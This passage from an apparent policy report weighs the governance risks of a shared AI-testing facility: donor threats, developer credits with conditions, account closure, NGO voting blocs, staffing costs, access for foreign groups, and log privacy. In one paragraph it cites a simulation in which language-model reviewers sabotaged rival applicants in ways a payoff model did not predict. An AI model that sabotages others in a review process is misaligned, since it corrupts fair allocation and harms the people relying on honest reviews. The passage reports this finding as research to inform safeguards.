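A foundation that gives $250,000 a year says it will leave unless the facility stops a study of how chatbots advise voters. The director has no power to stop a member's study, and the foundation shares a single board seat with the other funders. If it leaves when its agreement ends, the reserve covers the loss for a year. The rules offer less protection if three funders at the 25% limit leave together, because the reserve would then replace their money for only four months. Staggered agreements would slow a joint departure, but a facility that depends on donors can't rule it out.

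A company under test can apply pressure through gifts as well as threats. According to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026), METR's August inquiry used credits from OpenAI to pay for a model from the family involved in the Hugging Face break-in, though METR disclosed the credits and reached its own conclusions. If an AI developer offered the facility $400,000 of free credits and asked to see the test prompts first, the facility would have to refuse because the offer exceeds the 25% limit and comes with a condition. It could accept up to $250,000 of credits for a common pool that any member may use. The income test should also keep out any research group the company sets up to join as a member.

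The company could then close the facility's account. All ten members share that account, so the company could not quietly cut off one critic and keep the rest. The contract requires the company to give 60 days' notice and a written reason before closing the account, and the facility publishes that reason. But the company can refuse to sign such a contract. The members could still test open models, but they would need a law requiring access to test a closed one.

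The NGOs might also try to take over. Suppose that every member ranked the other nine proposals from 1 (best) to 9, and that all ten proposals were equally good. If everyone ranked honestly, each proposal would average 5. If every NGO ranked the other five NGOs first and the four universities last, while the universities ranked honestly, NGO proposals would average 3.9 and university proposals 6.7. The NGOs would probably take the top six places.

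The facility's rules prevent this because NGOs rank only university proposals. The bloc can decide which university does well, but it gains no hours. It is also one vote short of changing the quotas. It has only three board seats and would need two more votes even if both public-interest members sided with it.

An NGO and a university could still agree to rank each other highly, and a group may hurt a rival even when it gains nothing by doing so. In a simulation of applicants reviewing one another, *When Reviews Gate Access* (2026) found that language-model reviewers committed sabotage that a payoff-based model did not predict. The smallest pool in the simulation was 50, so it is only a rough guide to ten organisations whose staff know one another. The outside specialists are the main protection against such collusion and sabotage. The separate pools also have a drawback, because even in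 a year when the universities have the best ideas, hours can't move to them unless seven members vote to change the split.

### What the rules cost

Staff would cost more than computing. At an assumed $3 an hour, the processors would take $300,000 of the budget. An auditor, an engineer, a coordinator and a specialist to inspect files would take $500,000 if each cost $125,000, leaving $200,000 for test questions, outside reviewers and legal advice. The two rounds need up to 96 reviews, which at two hours each would take about 26 of the 150 days' work that members owe. The simplest way to save money is to open without a closed model, which removes most of the specialist's job as well as the risk of theft.

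With two review rounds a year, a group with a new idea may wait six months, twice NAIRR's limit. Monthly rounds would leave too few proposals to compare. Projects that fit within the equal shares or the incident reserve can start sooner, but a large, non-urgent project that misses the deadline has to wait for the next round.

Small and foreign groups can be at a disadvantage even when the rules admit them. NAIRR requires users to work through an organisation based in the United States. ALMA is more open. *Solar Observing with the Atacama Large Millimeter-Submillimeter Array* (2022) describes an "open skies" policy that lets people from outside its partner regions apply. But Carpenter and Corvillón found that proposals from Chile, East Asia and non-partner regions tended to rank below average under both the old panels and the new peer review system. Chileans made up 3–6% of reviewers under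 the new system, compared with a target of 10% on the panels. The figures don't show whether reviewers were biased or the proposals differed in quality.

Equal shares help here because they don't depend on anybody's ranking. The facility could also accept proposals in several languages and help first-time applicants write them. It can't give a foreign group access to the closed model if export controls or a developer's contract forbid it.

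Logs may also discourage people from investigating sensitive subjects, even if nobody misuses the records. The sealed log reduces this risk inside the facility, and the facility can keep project titles private until the results come out. A court could still order the facility to hand over what it holds, which is another reason to delete the log's contents after 90 days. On a developer's own servers, the shared account hides which group sent a prompt, but a run of questions about eating disorders still reveals the subject. Only double-blind testing, which needs the developer's agreement, would hide the subject too.
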